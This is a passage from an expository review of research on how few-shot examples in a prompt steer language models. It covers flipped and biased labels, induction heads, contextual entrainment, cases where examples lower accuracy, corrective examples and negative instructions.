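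On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B scored 70 with the definitions alone (on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100). Adding correctly labelled examples raised this to 81, while adding examples with the two labels swapped lowered it to 43, even though the correct definitions were still in the prompt. The definitions gave little protection, since the model scored 40 with the swapped examples alone. The much smaller Mistral-7B fell from 55 to 46 when swapped examples were added to the definitions. But on sentences from party manifestos, where only two of the 49 labels were swapped, the examples still helped both models.

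These results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the best models of late 2026. Models of this kind can no longer be called generally insensitive to labels, since they respond to them, often strongly. But a few contrary examples may only confuse them. It is still unknown whether the strongest current models would adopt a flipped rule or treat it as an error.

### Majority-label and recency bias

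Correct labels can also mislead, through their numbers and their order. Suppose the firm wants a model to decide whether its help pages answer a customer's question, and gives it four examples:

- Question: Will you stock umbrellas next year? Answered: no
- Question: When do you open? Answered: yes
- Question: Do you deliver on Sundays? Answered: yes
- Question: How do I return a coat? Answered: yes
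- Question: Will coats be cheaper in May? Answered:

The right answer to the last question is "no", but two biases favour "yes". Majority-label bias is the tendency to give the most common label in the examples, and recency bias is the tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues identified both in GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). If the firm moved the "no" example to fourth place, the biases would favour different answers, and recency bias might be the stronger. With three positive film reviews followed by one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, although the test set was balanced. Reordering one set of four examples could change the model's accuracy from 54% to 93%.

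Even a single correct example can make a model less accurate. On a task with 14 topics, adding one example lowered GPT-3's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the example's label.

Their remedy measures the tilt and divides it out. They replaced the question with something empty, such as "N/A", to see which answer the prompt favours by itself. Say the firm's prompt gives "N/A" a 70% chance of "yes" and 30% of "no", while the question about coats gets 60% and 40%. These figures are invented. Dividing each probability by its empty-input counterpart gives

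yes: 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86  no: 0.40 / 0.30 ≈ 1.33

and the answer changes to "no". The question had made "yes" less likely than the prompt alone did, but not by enough to overcome the tilt. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks.

Models are less accurate when every example has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples labelled "cat", then a description of a dog. None got more than 12% right, against 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. Calibration left a gap of 40 points. Adding one correctly labelled "dog" example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but putting the same example first had no effect.

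Liu also replaced the labels with various nonsense words and found that the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence against the Bayesian account, under which meaningless labels should carry little weight. But in a related four-label test, the right word was about as improbable with no examples, even though the models usually ranked it above the other labels. The models may not have expected a one-word label. The result would also be expected if the models had inferred a concept such as "answer with one of these words".

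Liu's main result applies directly to steering. If all five of the firm's demonstrations show the assistant admitting ignorance, they fit the rule "always admit ignorance". Adding some examples in which the assistant plainly answers questions it can answer would exclude that rule. The danger may be smaller in a chatbot, because the models in the main test had no instruction training, and the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points in one instruction-trained model.

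Recency bias isn't a fixed feature of language models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced label learning in one family of models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and found attention heads that suppress the most recently seen label. These heads offset a recency bias that the model would show without them.

### Ambiguous demonstrations

Examples can have correct, balanced labels and still teach the wrong rule, as with the film and restaurant reviews that GPT-3 sorted by sentiment although topic fitted the labels equally well. Si and colleagues compared four ways of steering a model towards a chosen rule:

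- label words that name the intended feature, such as "movie" and "food" in place of 1 and 0
- an instruction, such as to classify by topic
- a short explanation after each example that gives the reason for its label
- examples that only the intended rule fits, in place of half the ambiguous ones

The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models followed the less obvious rule.

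| Change to the prompt | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful label words | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Unambiguous examples | +18.6 | +21.1 |

In the film and restaurant case, the instruction raised sorting by topic from 7.6% to 98.9%, and the label words raised it to 99.5%. Rules unrelated to meaning were much harder to impose. In a task that asked whether one sentence implies another, Si and colleagues tried to make the models answer by whether the two sentences used the same words. Explaining that rule made the original GPT-3 follow it 19.5 percentage points less often than it did with the ambiguous examples alone. In another case, an instruction to sort by the source of the text lowered adherence by 10.2 points.

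Unambiguous examples were the most dependable change on that task. They didn't always produce the largest gain, but their worst result across five alternative rules and both models was a loss of 0.6 points. A prompt writer can often find the ambiguity by asking what else all the examples have in common. In the firm's case, every question was medical.

### Heads that copy false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied where in a model wrong labels take effect. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with consistently swapped labels, using 11 models and 14 datasets. A model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and they used a technique called the logit lens to read off the answer each layer would give if it were the last.

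Prompts with correct labels and prompts with false labels gave similar accuracy in the early layers. Beyond a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking, because stopping the computation early gave better answers. With false labels, the full GPT-J got 37.4% right on average, and switching off all the layers after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. With correct labels, the same change lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

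Switching off only the attention heads in those late layers worked almost as well, which suggested that some heads were copying the false labels. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples, especially examples in the same class as the new input. They called these false induction heads. In a toy prompt that labelled vegetables as "sport", such a head would link "beet" to the label after "tomato" and make "sport" more likely.

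Halawi and colleagues then removed the five heads in GPT-J that best fitted this description, about 1% of the total, by setting their output to zero. The accuracy gap between correct and false labels shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers had chosen the original five using only the toy prompts, so the result on 14 other datasets is good evidence that these heads do something general. The result is also compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that models can learn from correct examples largely without induction heads.

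Most of the gap remained, however. When only half the labels were false, removing the heads closed 15% of it on average, and on one hate-speech dataset the gap grew slightly. Other components must contribute, and *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two more groups of heads involved in handling false examples. Liu's results also suggest that other parts of the model can still produce the wrong answer when the main heads are removed. In the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, removing the heads that most promoted the repeated label did nothing to restore the right answer, and it lowered accuracy on balanced prompts. But transplanting the activity of four heads from a run with correct labels closed 88% of the gap, which shows that those heads can carry the right answer.

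### Missed corrections and learned mistakes

Whether a model should follow the labels in its examples depends on whether they are correct. Doctors call a test result "positive" even when it is bad news, so a clinic's correct labels might resemble flipped sentiment labels. A model that ignored them would miss what the clinic means by "positive". But if someone had accidentally swapped two columns while preparing the examples, a model that followed the labels would learn the mistake.

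The same behaviour can be a different failure depending on whether the labels were flipped by accident or on purpose. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's agreement with the true sentiment fell from about 90% to 47%, and its agreement with the flipped labels rose from about 10% to 53%. The examples backfired by 43 points if the flip was accidental. If it was intended, they had a signed effect of +43 points, but the model still didn't follow the flipped labels almost half the time. Making the model more responsive to labels would help with an intended flip but do more damage with an accidental one.

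Both the number of errors and their pattern matter. *MIR-Bench* (2025) asked 15 models to work out rules from many examples, some with wrong answers. Performance suffered only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples was wrong, and it was still decent when three in four were. Warning the models about the errors generally made no significant difference. A typo in one of the firm's examples is probably harmless, because scattered errors don't suggest a different rule. A misunderstanding that runs through all the examples does suggest one, so it is not harmless. Halawi and colleagues point out that people often make consistent mistakes, as when an inexperienced programmer always uses the same wrong command. Wrong answers that the prompt explicitly labels as wrong are a separate case.

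A model can avoid both failures if the input shows when the new rule applies. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on images that contradicted what training had led them to expect. Sixteen examples greatly raised the probability of correct answers on those images and left it largely unchanged on ordinary ones. When text labels are flipped, nothing in the input, such as a film review, shows that "positive" has changed its meaning.

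Written rules could supply the missing cue, but only if the examples agree with them. Mishra and colleagues also swapped the two definitions in the codebook but left the old labels on the examples. Llama-3.3-70B then scored 39 against the new definitions on the reports from Pakistan. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 79. If a firm rewrites its policy but leaves old examples in the prompt, its assistant may therefore still follow the old policy.

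## Comparisons with and without examples: copied formats and lost accuracy

Most label experiments compare one set of examples with another, so they show what a model takes from its examples but not whether it would have done better without them. When researchers also test models without examples, whether examples help depends on the task. Worked solutions often make capable models worse at mathematics, while examples still usually help models sort texts into categories. Some of the losses occur because models copy the examples' format, and some of the apparent gains are due to faulty scoring.

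### From a repeated token to a copied answer

Format copying begins with single tokens. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more probable as the next token. This effect is called contextual entrainment. If "Paris is part of France" comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", the word "France" becomes more probable, although the answer is Japan. Entrainment is broader than the copying done by induction heads, which make a token more probable only when the token that preceded it appears again.

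The effect then compounds. Once the model has written "Paris", the next word of the copied sentence becomes more probable too, and so on to the full stop. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured this by averaging the change in log-probability over the n tokens of a sentence:

entrainment = (1/n) × Σ [log p(tᵢ | sentence in prompt) − log p(tᵢ | sentence not in prompt)]

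Each token tᵢ is scored as a continuation of the question and the sentence's earlier tokens. The average across six models was about 2.0, which makes each token roughly seven times as probable. For a six-token sentence, that multiplies the probability by 7⁶, or more than 100,000, though the starting probability is usually tiny.

The examples in a prompt may all have the same length, the same closing phrase, or the same order of working and answer. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, recorded how quickly a model picks up one such feature. They gave Qwen2.5-7B worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each ending with four hash signs and the final number, but did not tell it to use that ending. With one example, 96.5% of the model's responses lacked a valid answer in this format. The figure was 39.9% with four examples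 and 4.6% with sixteen.

Models can also copy a way of reasoning from examples. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gives an answer first and justifies it afterwards. On one problem it began with "16 liters", calculated the correct figure of 15, and then returned to 16. When Pushkin and colleagues used Llama's own correct solutions as examples, it got 73% to 78% of new problems right. With human-written solutions, which show the working before the answer, it got 78% to 80%. Llama's own solutions probably reinforced its tendency to answer before working through the problem.

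This is how a copied layout can change an answer as well as its appearance. A model's written working helps it reach the answer, so brief examples can leave it with too little working. If all the firm's demonstrations are two sentences long, its assistant may give a two-sentence reply to a tax question that needs a page of calculation. (A model can also copy the format of its examples while refusing the request, as some safety experiments show.)

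### What one sentence in the prompt can do

Liu and Chu also tested whether entrainment leads to wrong answers. They used short factual questions covering 16 relations, such as which country a city is in, and placed a single sentence before each question. They measured entrainment in 26 models. For the main accuracy test, they used three models, each in a base version, which has learned only to predict text, and an instruction-trained version.

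| Sentence before the question | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 79.2% | 74.1% |
| True, about something else ("Paris is part of France") | 44.7% | 73.0% | 55.9% |
| False, about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France") | 22.4% | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 75.4% | 80.8% | 69.8% |

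The large fall from 79.4% to 22.4% is weaker evidence of copying than the results for the true sentence. Anyone who reads that Tokyo is part of France and is then asked about Tokyo might take the first statement as a premise, whereas the true sentence contradicts nothing. The true sentence still lowered accuracy in five of the six models, and base Gemma-2-9B fell from 57.0% to 7.6%. The model's own earlier answer lowered accuracy in only two models. The average fall in the last row comes entirely from the instruction-trained Gemma, which lost 27.6 points.

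The experiment shows that text in a prompt can cause errors without being false, although it used a lone sentence rather than a demonstration. Instruction training reduced the average damage in all three model families but didn't remove it.

Larger models were less likely to repeat the sentence. On survey questions about people's values, entrainment fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). But the sentence raised the probability of other statements on similar topics more in large models than in small ones. Liu and Chu suggest that small models rely more on copying tokens, while large ones pick up topic and style. If they are right, searching a large model's answers for repeated phrases will miss much of what the model has taken from the examples.

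Liu and Chu then roughly halved entrainment by switching off the 2% to 4% of attention heads most involved in it. In the instruction-trained Llama, this raised accuracy after a true sentence from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to the 82.8% it scored without the sentence. In base Gemma, it raised accuracy only from 7.8% to 9.3%, compared with 61.5% without the sentence. Copying by these heads therefore explains most of the accuracy loss in Llama but almost none of it in Gemma.

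### Better layout, worse mathematics

For several years, the standard way to make a model reason in steps was to show it chain-of-thought examples, which are problems with their working written out. Recent models usually write out their working without such examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the examples still help, and found a fault in how people had measured this.

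Widely used scoring software took the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put their answer inside a marked box, as instructed, and the software scored some correct answers as wrong. Examples led models to use the layout the software expected, so their reasoning appeared to improve. Once Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the box, the prompt without examples scored higher than every other prompt in that comparison.

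The hash-sign format causes the same problem. Pushkin and colleagues scored Qwen's solutions twice, first by looking for the hash signs and then by asking the model to state its final number.

| Number of examples | Accuracy by hash signs | Accuracy by asking for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

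Both columns cover the same solutions. The second column shows that the model learned from the examples where to put the answer, while its mathematical accuracy fell slightly. The first column alone seems to show it learning mathematics.

With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, among others, mostly with eight examples. They used 1,319 school maths problems (the GSM8K test set) and 5,000 harder competition problems (MATH). In most cases, recent models were about as accurate with examples as without them, or less accurate. Nearly every way of choosing examples made Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B less accurate on the competition problems. On the school problems, a few ways of choosing them beat the prompt without examples by about 0.2 points. Weaker and older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still gained substantially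 from examples.

In many of these results, the examples failed to raise accuracy but didn't lower it. Even when the average stays the same, many individual answers can change. Llama-3.1-8B failed 183 school problems without examples and 182 with eight, but it failed only 91 problems both times, so it gained 92 correct answers and lost 91. Almost any change to a prompt will alter some answers, so the content of the examples may not explain all of these changes. Still, this result fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore examples. They based it partly on a test in which replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to accuracy.

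### Clear losses

Pushkin and colleagues found one clear case in which examples made the results worse. They gave three models between 1 and 16 randomly chosen examples of school problems and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the score with human-written examples at whichever number of examples worked best.

| Model | No examples | Best with examples | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
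| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 74.2% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 87.6% | −1.0 point |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 80.3% | +13.0 points |

Mathstral, which its developer trained specifically for mathematics, lost almost ten points even under the most favourable conditions. Pushkin and colleagues report a loss of about five points for Qwen too, but that figure excludes its scores without an added instruction about the answer format. Llama gained a great deal from the examples, but did slightly better (81.4%) with no examples and the single line "Let's think step by step".

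The losses are larger in reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models with examples that should have been ideal. For each test question, the prompt included the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Two of the five models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions in training.

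Every model did worse with the examples than without them on both tests, and the losses grew as Wang and colleagues added more. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered scores by about 6 to 16 points and three lowered them by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one example lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. AIME has only 30 problems, so its figures are noisy, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every model.

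One example problem used the digits 1 to 8, and its solution split them into two groups that each added up to about 18. The test problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. In its responses, the model reused the two groups and the 18, although the new problem required something else. The similarity between the problems, which would normally seem a good reason to choose the example, encouraged the model to treat them as the same problem.

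Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, found that examples lowered accuracy on a far easier task. Fourteen models read a short commentary on a penalty shootout and had to name the winner, under ordinary rules or one of six altered versions, such as a point for every miss. Average accuracy was 94.6% without examples and 81.8% with three examples, a loss of 12.8 points. The loss was 11.8 points under ordinary rules, so the altered rules were not the main reason. When every miss earned a point, adding examples lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 89% to 67% and Gemma-2-27B's from 48% to 7%.

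However, the comparison is flawed because the questions in the three-example condition came from the half that models had found harder. If every error without examples had fallen in that half, its error rate would have been 10.8%, double the 5.4% average. The error rate with examples was 18.2%, so on this rough calculation harder questions explain at most 5.4 points of the 12.8-point increase. The two reasoning models provide stronger evidence, because they had made no errors on any of the games without examples. With examples, their average accuracy was between 91% and 99%, depending on the rules. Their accuracy had no room to improve, but harder games alone should not have lowered it.

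### Where examples still help

On classification tasks, by contrast, examples raised accuracy in 19 of the 20 comparisons in *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026). The paper tested GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B on five tasks, including sorting news by topic and detecting sarcasm, using prompts with no examples and with four. Each model did every task both with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 gained between 0.6 and 3.6 points, while Qwen gained up to 13.6.

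The only loss in accuracy came when Qwen sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, a difference of about 15 of the 500 questions. When it reasoned first, examples raised its accuracy on the same task by 8 points, so reasoning doesn't always make examples harmful.

Examples also help when they contain something the model can't easily guess. *Using (Not-so) Large Language Models to Generate Simulation Models* (2025) tested whether models could translate descriptions into a formal notation for chemical reactions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86% with five examples to 99% with more, levelling off at around 20 to 30. A model can't follow a notation whose rules it hasn't seen, whereas it learns little from another worked solution to a school problem it already knows how to solve. Examples also help with categories such as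 sarcasm, whose boundaries people draw differently, because they show where the people who labelled the data drew them.

Even among classification tasks, the gains vary widely. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested open models on classifying Ukrainian news by topic and Ukrainian court cases by outcome. Across the ten models with valid results, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news but only 3.4 on court cases. The study cut the court examples to 300 characters to fit the smaller models, which may have removed much of what made them useful. With examples, Llama-3.3-70B lost 2.5 points on news and 1.0 on court cases, and Qwen3-14B lost 0.5 on court cases, but none of these losses was statistically significant.

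### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

Adding more examples can undo part of the gain from the first few. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 examples of software requirements and had them decide whether each new requirement described what a program should do or a quality such as its security. On the larger of two data sets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start. On the smaller data set, it either gave every requirement the same label or guessed when it had more than 20 examples.

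Performance on other tasks can also rise and then fall as examples are added. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 2.0's performance improved with examples of algebra problems, levelled off at about ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50, with or without its reasoning mode. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), GPT-4o got better and then worse at detecting deception, while Llama 3.1 kept improving on two of the data sets.

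Adding examples can lower a model's score from its peak without causing a backfire, as long as the score stays above what the model achieves without examples. If a model scores 70% without examples, 85% with ten and 80% with a hundred, the last 90 did harm, but the full set still has a signed effect of +10 points. Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern on a four-category task in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026). Its F1 score was 52.5 without examples, rose sharply with one, then lost nearly all of that gain with eight, falling to 55.3 as the model began to produce malformed answers. GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse pattern. Its score dipped from 84.5 to 82.5 with one example, a small backfire, then rose to 89.7 with eight. Testing only one example would have led to the wrong conclusion about either model.

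The theory's three-concept example also predicts a rise followed by a fall, but these curves don't confirm it. Tang and colleagues mostly chose the examples whose wording was closest to each new requirement, so the first five were the closest matches and a set of 160 had to include much weaker ones. The fall may be due to the larger number of examples, their lower relevance, or both.

### Style, distraction and length

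If an unfamiliar style causes the losses, examples in the model's own style should lower accuracy less. Pushkin and colleagues tested this by replacing the human-written solutions with ones the model had written itself. Mathstral's accuracy rose from at most 74.2% to between 81.6% and 83.6%, close to the 83.8% it scored without examples. Qwen scored about a point higher than it did without examples. They kept only solutions with correct answers, so these examples may have come from easier problems. Still, the Mathstral results are good evidence that the style of the human-written solutions caused most of that model's loss in accuracy.

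The losses in Wang and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain by style, because two of their models had trained on solutions in the same style as the examples. Distraction by the examples' content is a better explanation. When they let a model reason with an example in view but removed it before the final answer, accuracy recovered somewhat, though not to the level without examples. They then had models compare the example with the new problem, write down which techniques carried over, and solve the problem without seeing the example's worked solution. On AIME, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.0% without examples to 48.0%. Taking the most common answer from three ordinary attempts gave 46.7%, so much of the gain came from the extra computation, and the useful content of the examples added only a little.

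A third possibility is that long prompts do harm whatever they contain. Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far each model's activations moved. In Llama-3.3-70B, length alone accounted for 79% of the change that the examples had caused. Across ten models, larger activation changes due to the examples' content tended to go with larger accuracy gains on the news task (a rank correlation of 0.65, or 0.50 without one influential model). This counts against the idea that examples do harm simply by disturbing a model's internal state. But Ovcharov didn't measure accuracy with the random text, so the control can't show how many errors length alone would cause.

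Ovcharov also blocked Llama-3.3-70B from attending to the examples when it answered, and the model's accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%. That is a difference of seven questions out of 204, which is too few to prove Ovcharov's claim that the examples were actively harmful.

Wang and colleagues report that, for reasoning models, DeepSeek stopped using examples in its evaluations because they might lower accuracy, and OpenAI recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. Both positions are compatible with Anthropic's advice to use examples for format, tone and structure, because copying is useful when a developer wants a particular layout. It becomes a problem when the model already has a better way to reach the answer than the one the examples show.

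## Examples of what not to do

A developer who keeps seeing the same mistake may want to include it in the prompt, marked as wrong. Experiments have found that this can make similar mistakes either more or less likely. If models mostly copy examples, similar mistakes should become more likely, even when the example is marked as wrong. If models infer what the examples have in common, a clearly marked mistake should help, because it excludes a rule that good examples alone would allow.

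### Mistakes beside their corrections

In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) expected models to learn from their own errors. They had a model label eight example texts, then built a prompt that listed each text with the model's predicted label and the correct label. The prompt ended with a new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model had to supply the correct label. The comparison prompt contained the same eight texts with only their correct labels.

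The study tested four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 classification datasets, including sentiment, news topics and hate speech, and varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. On average, the two prompts did equally well when every prediction was right, but the corrective prompt did significantly worse once a quarter of the predictions were wrong, and the gap widened as that share rose. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's F1 scores on a two-label task (customer reviews) and a 14-label task (DBpedia, which sorts encyclopaedia entries by subject).

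| Share of predictions corrected | Reviews, ordinary prompt | Reviews, corrective prompt | DBpedia, ordinary prompt | DBpedia, corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 93.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 25% | 92.0 | 91.8 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| 50% | 93.5 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| 75% | 91.1 | 55.7 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| 100% | 91.1 | 8.0 | 78.8 | 12.8 |

When all eight examples overrule the model's prediction, they fit the rule "the correct label is never the predicted one", and the models seem to have followed it. Llama's first predictions on the reviews scored 91.1, so reversing every one would give about 8.9, and Llama scored 8.0 with the corrections in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's first predictions on film reviews scored 90.6, so reversing them would give about 9.4, and its "corrected" predictions scored 9.9. The result looks like the effect of flipped labels, although every label marked as correct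 was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models and disrupted their understanding of the task, but a confused model would guess and score about 50 on the reviews.

The proportion of errors probably misled the models. All eight examples showed a wrong first prediction, which suggests that the first prediction is always wrong, but on the reviews it was wrong only about 9% of the time. The DBpedia results fit this explanation. Ruling out one of 14 labels doesn't reveal the right one, so the model still has to read the text. With a mixture of right and wrong predictions, three of the four models gained from the corrections.

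The study had no condition without examples, so it can't show whether the examples raised or lowered the score, though a score of 8 on a two-label task is far worse than guessing. A preliminary test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results. A firm whose assistant checks its own drafts could run into the same problem. If every example shows the assistant replacing an overconfident draft, it may learn to replace sound drafts too.

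### Contrasts that help

Wrong answers proved useful as examples in mathematics. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on four sets of maths problems, with tasks that included solving a new problem, judging an answer and repairing a wrong one. The models were given eight example questions, each with one worked answer marked incorrect and one marked correct. These pairs beat correct answers alone in 85% of the combinations of model, problem set and task.

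The pairs made the prompt longer, so Alazraki and colleagues also tried 14 correct examples, which took up about the same space as eight pairs. The pairs still gave better results in over 80% of cases. The models usually did worse when each pair came with an explanation of the mistake. They didn't seem to need the explanations, because when the models had to judge answers and give reasons, human raters scored the reasons at 0.98 out of 2 after plain pairs and 1.01 after pairs with explanations, compared with 0.68 after correct answers only.

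Two differences from the corrective prompt may explain the better result. First, a wrong answer with its working shows where the reasoning failed, which a wrong label can't do. Second, a model solving a new problem has no first answer to reject. In the repair task it did, but that answer was always wrong, so a habit of rejecting it could only help. Compared with showing only correct answers, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on the repair task and by 1.6 points on new problems, where the results were uneven. Command R fell from 77.6% to 70.1% on one set of problems, while an updated Command R+ rose from 75.6% to 86.3% on another.

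Alazraki and colleagues did not test the models without examples either. Worked solutions often make capable models worse at mathematics, so some of the gain may only have undone harm caused by the correct examples. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) includes a test without examples. The task was to find a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times a program repeats a loop, which helps prove the program correct. The prompts showed answers to similar problems, and each wrong answer came with the reason it had failed. The table gives the share of problems solved within 50 attempts.

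| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Mistral-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 21% |
| Correct answers only | 76% | 73% |
| Wrong answers only | 34% | 23% |
| Both | 71% | 68% |

Wrong answers alone lowered GPT-4o's score by 6 points and raised Mistral-large's by 2, so they had little consistent effect. Adding wrong answers to correct ones lowered both models' scores, the opposite of the result in mathematics. (The paper's text gives 61% instead of 71% for GPT-4o with both kinds of answer.)

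The similarity of the examples may explain this. In one case from the paper, the example problem differed from the new one only in its final condition, so a correct answer would almost reveal the solution, whereas a wrong answer would rule out only one of many possible wrong answers. The best proportion of wrong examples may also depend on the task. In *C-ICL* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model extracted names and relations from text. As wrong examples replaced right ones, with the total number fixed, scores rose at first and then fluctuated.

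### Forbidden words

Developers more often forbid a behaviour, as in "do not mention our competitors", than show an example of it. Experiments on prohibitions are only indirect evidence about negative examples, because a prohibition is an instruction rather than a demonstration. But they do test whether putting something in the prompt makes it more likely to appear in the answer, which is a worry with both.

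Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The key measure is the word's pull, which Rana calls semantic pressure. It is the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it. Rana then drew 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place and fitted a curve to the share that broke it:

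violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.95 + 2.76 × pull))

This gives about 5% for a word with no pull, 17% for a pull of one half and 45% for a word that the model would otherwise be certain to use. (Rana's first version contained several errors, and these figures come from a corrected rerun.)

The violation rate alone makes bans look least useful where they actually do the most. Rana reports how much the ban changed the word's probability, separately for prompts where the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban and prompts where it didn't. For words with a pull of at least 80%, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 on 465 prompts and by 0.19 on the other 438. The average is

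(465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903 ≈ 0.56

| Pull of the word | Violation rate with the ban | Average change in the word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% | up by about 1 point |
| 80% or more | 44% | down by about 56 points |

On average, the bans worked well for strong words and made almost no difference for weak ones, although the paper's subtitle is "Why Negative Constraints Backfire". The ban raised the forbidden word's probability on about 16% of all prompts (27% of those where the model broke the ban and 13% of those where it obeyed). Some of these increases are probably numerical noise, but not all. Among the 62 low-pull prompts where the ban failed, the probability rose by 41 points on average. Selection explains part of that increase, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word ends up as the most likely answer.

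The model's internal activity differed between successes and failures only in the last six of its 28 layers. The feed-forward networks there, which process each token separately, pushed towards the forbidden word in both cases, but harder in failures. Attention pushed against it, but less strongly in failures. Rana then replaced late-layer activations with those from the same prompt without the ban. This raised the word's probability by up to 38 points where the model had obeyed, and lowered it by up to 15 points where it hadn't. The late layers therefore carry the ban's effect, which in some failures is to make the word more likely. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so attention to the word doesn't explain the failures.

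Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report a far larger effect in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. The title refers to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of something may think of it more. They tested nine open models of up to 20 billion parameters on prompts from a set of 5,000, each with a topic, an instruction not to mention a certain word, and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the forbidden word's log-probability after the filler, minus a baseline, its average log-probability after the longest fillers. In Qwen3-14B, the difference peaked at 17.3 bits when the filler was about the topic, which means the word was more than 100,000 times as probable as at baseline.

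However, both sides of that subtraction contain the ban. The result shows that the word is more probable soon after the prompt mentions it than much later, which contextual entrainment would produce with or without "do not". Mann and colleagues describe a matched prompt without the ban, but their main results don't use it. They also didn't measure the word's pull, and the closest they came was comparing types of filler. Text about the topic generally produced the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 attention heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect. The heads that raised the word's probability most were in the middle layers, whereas those that mattered in Rana's model were in the late layers.

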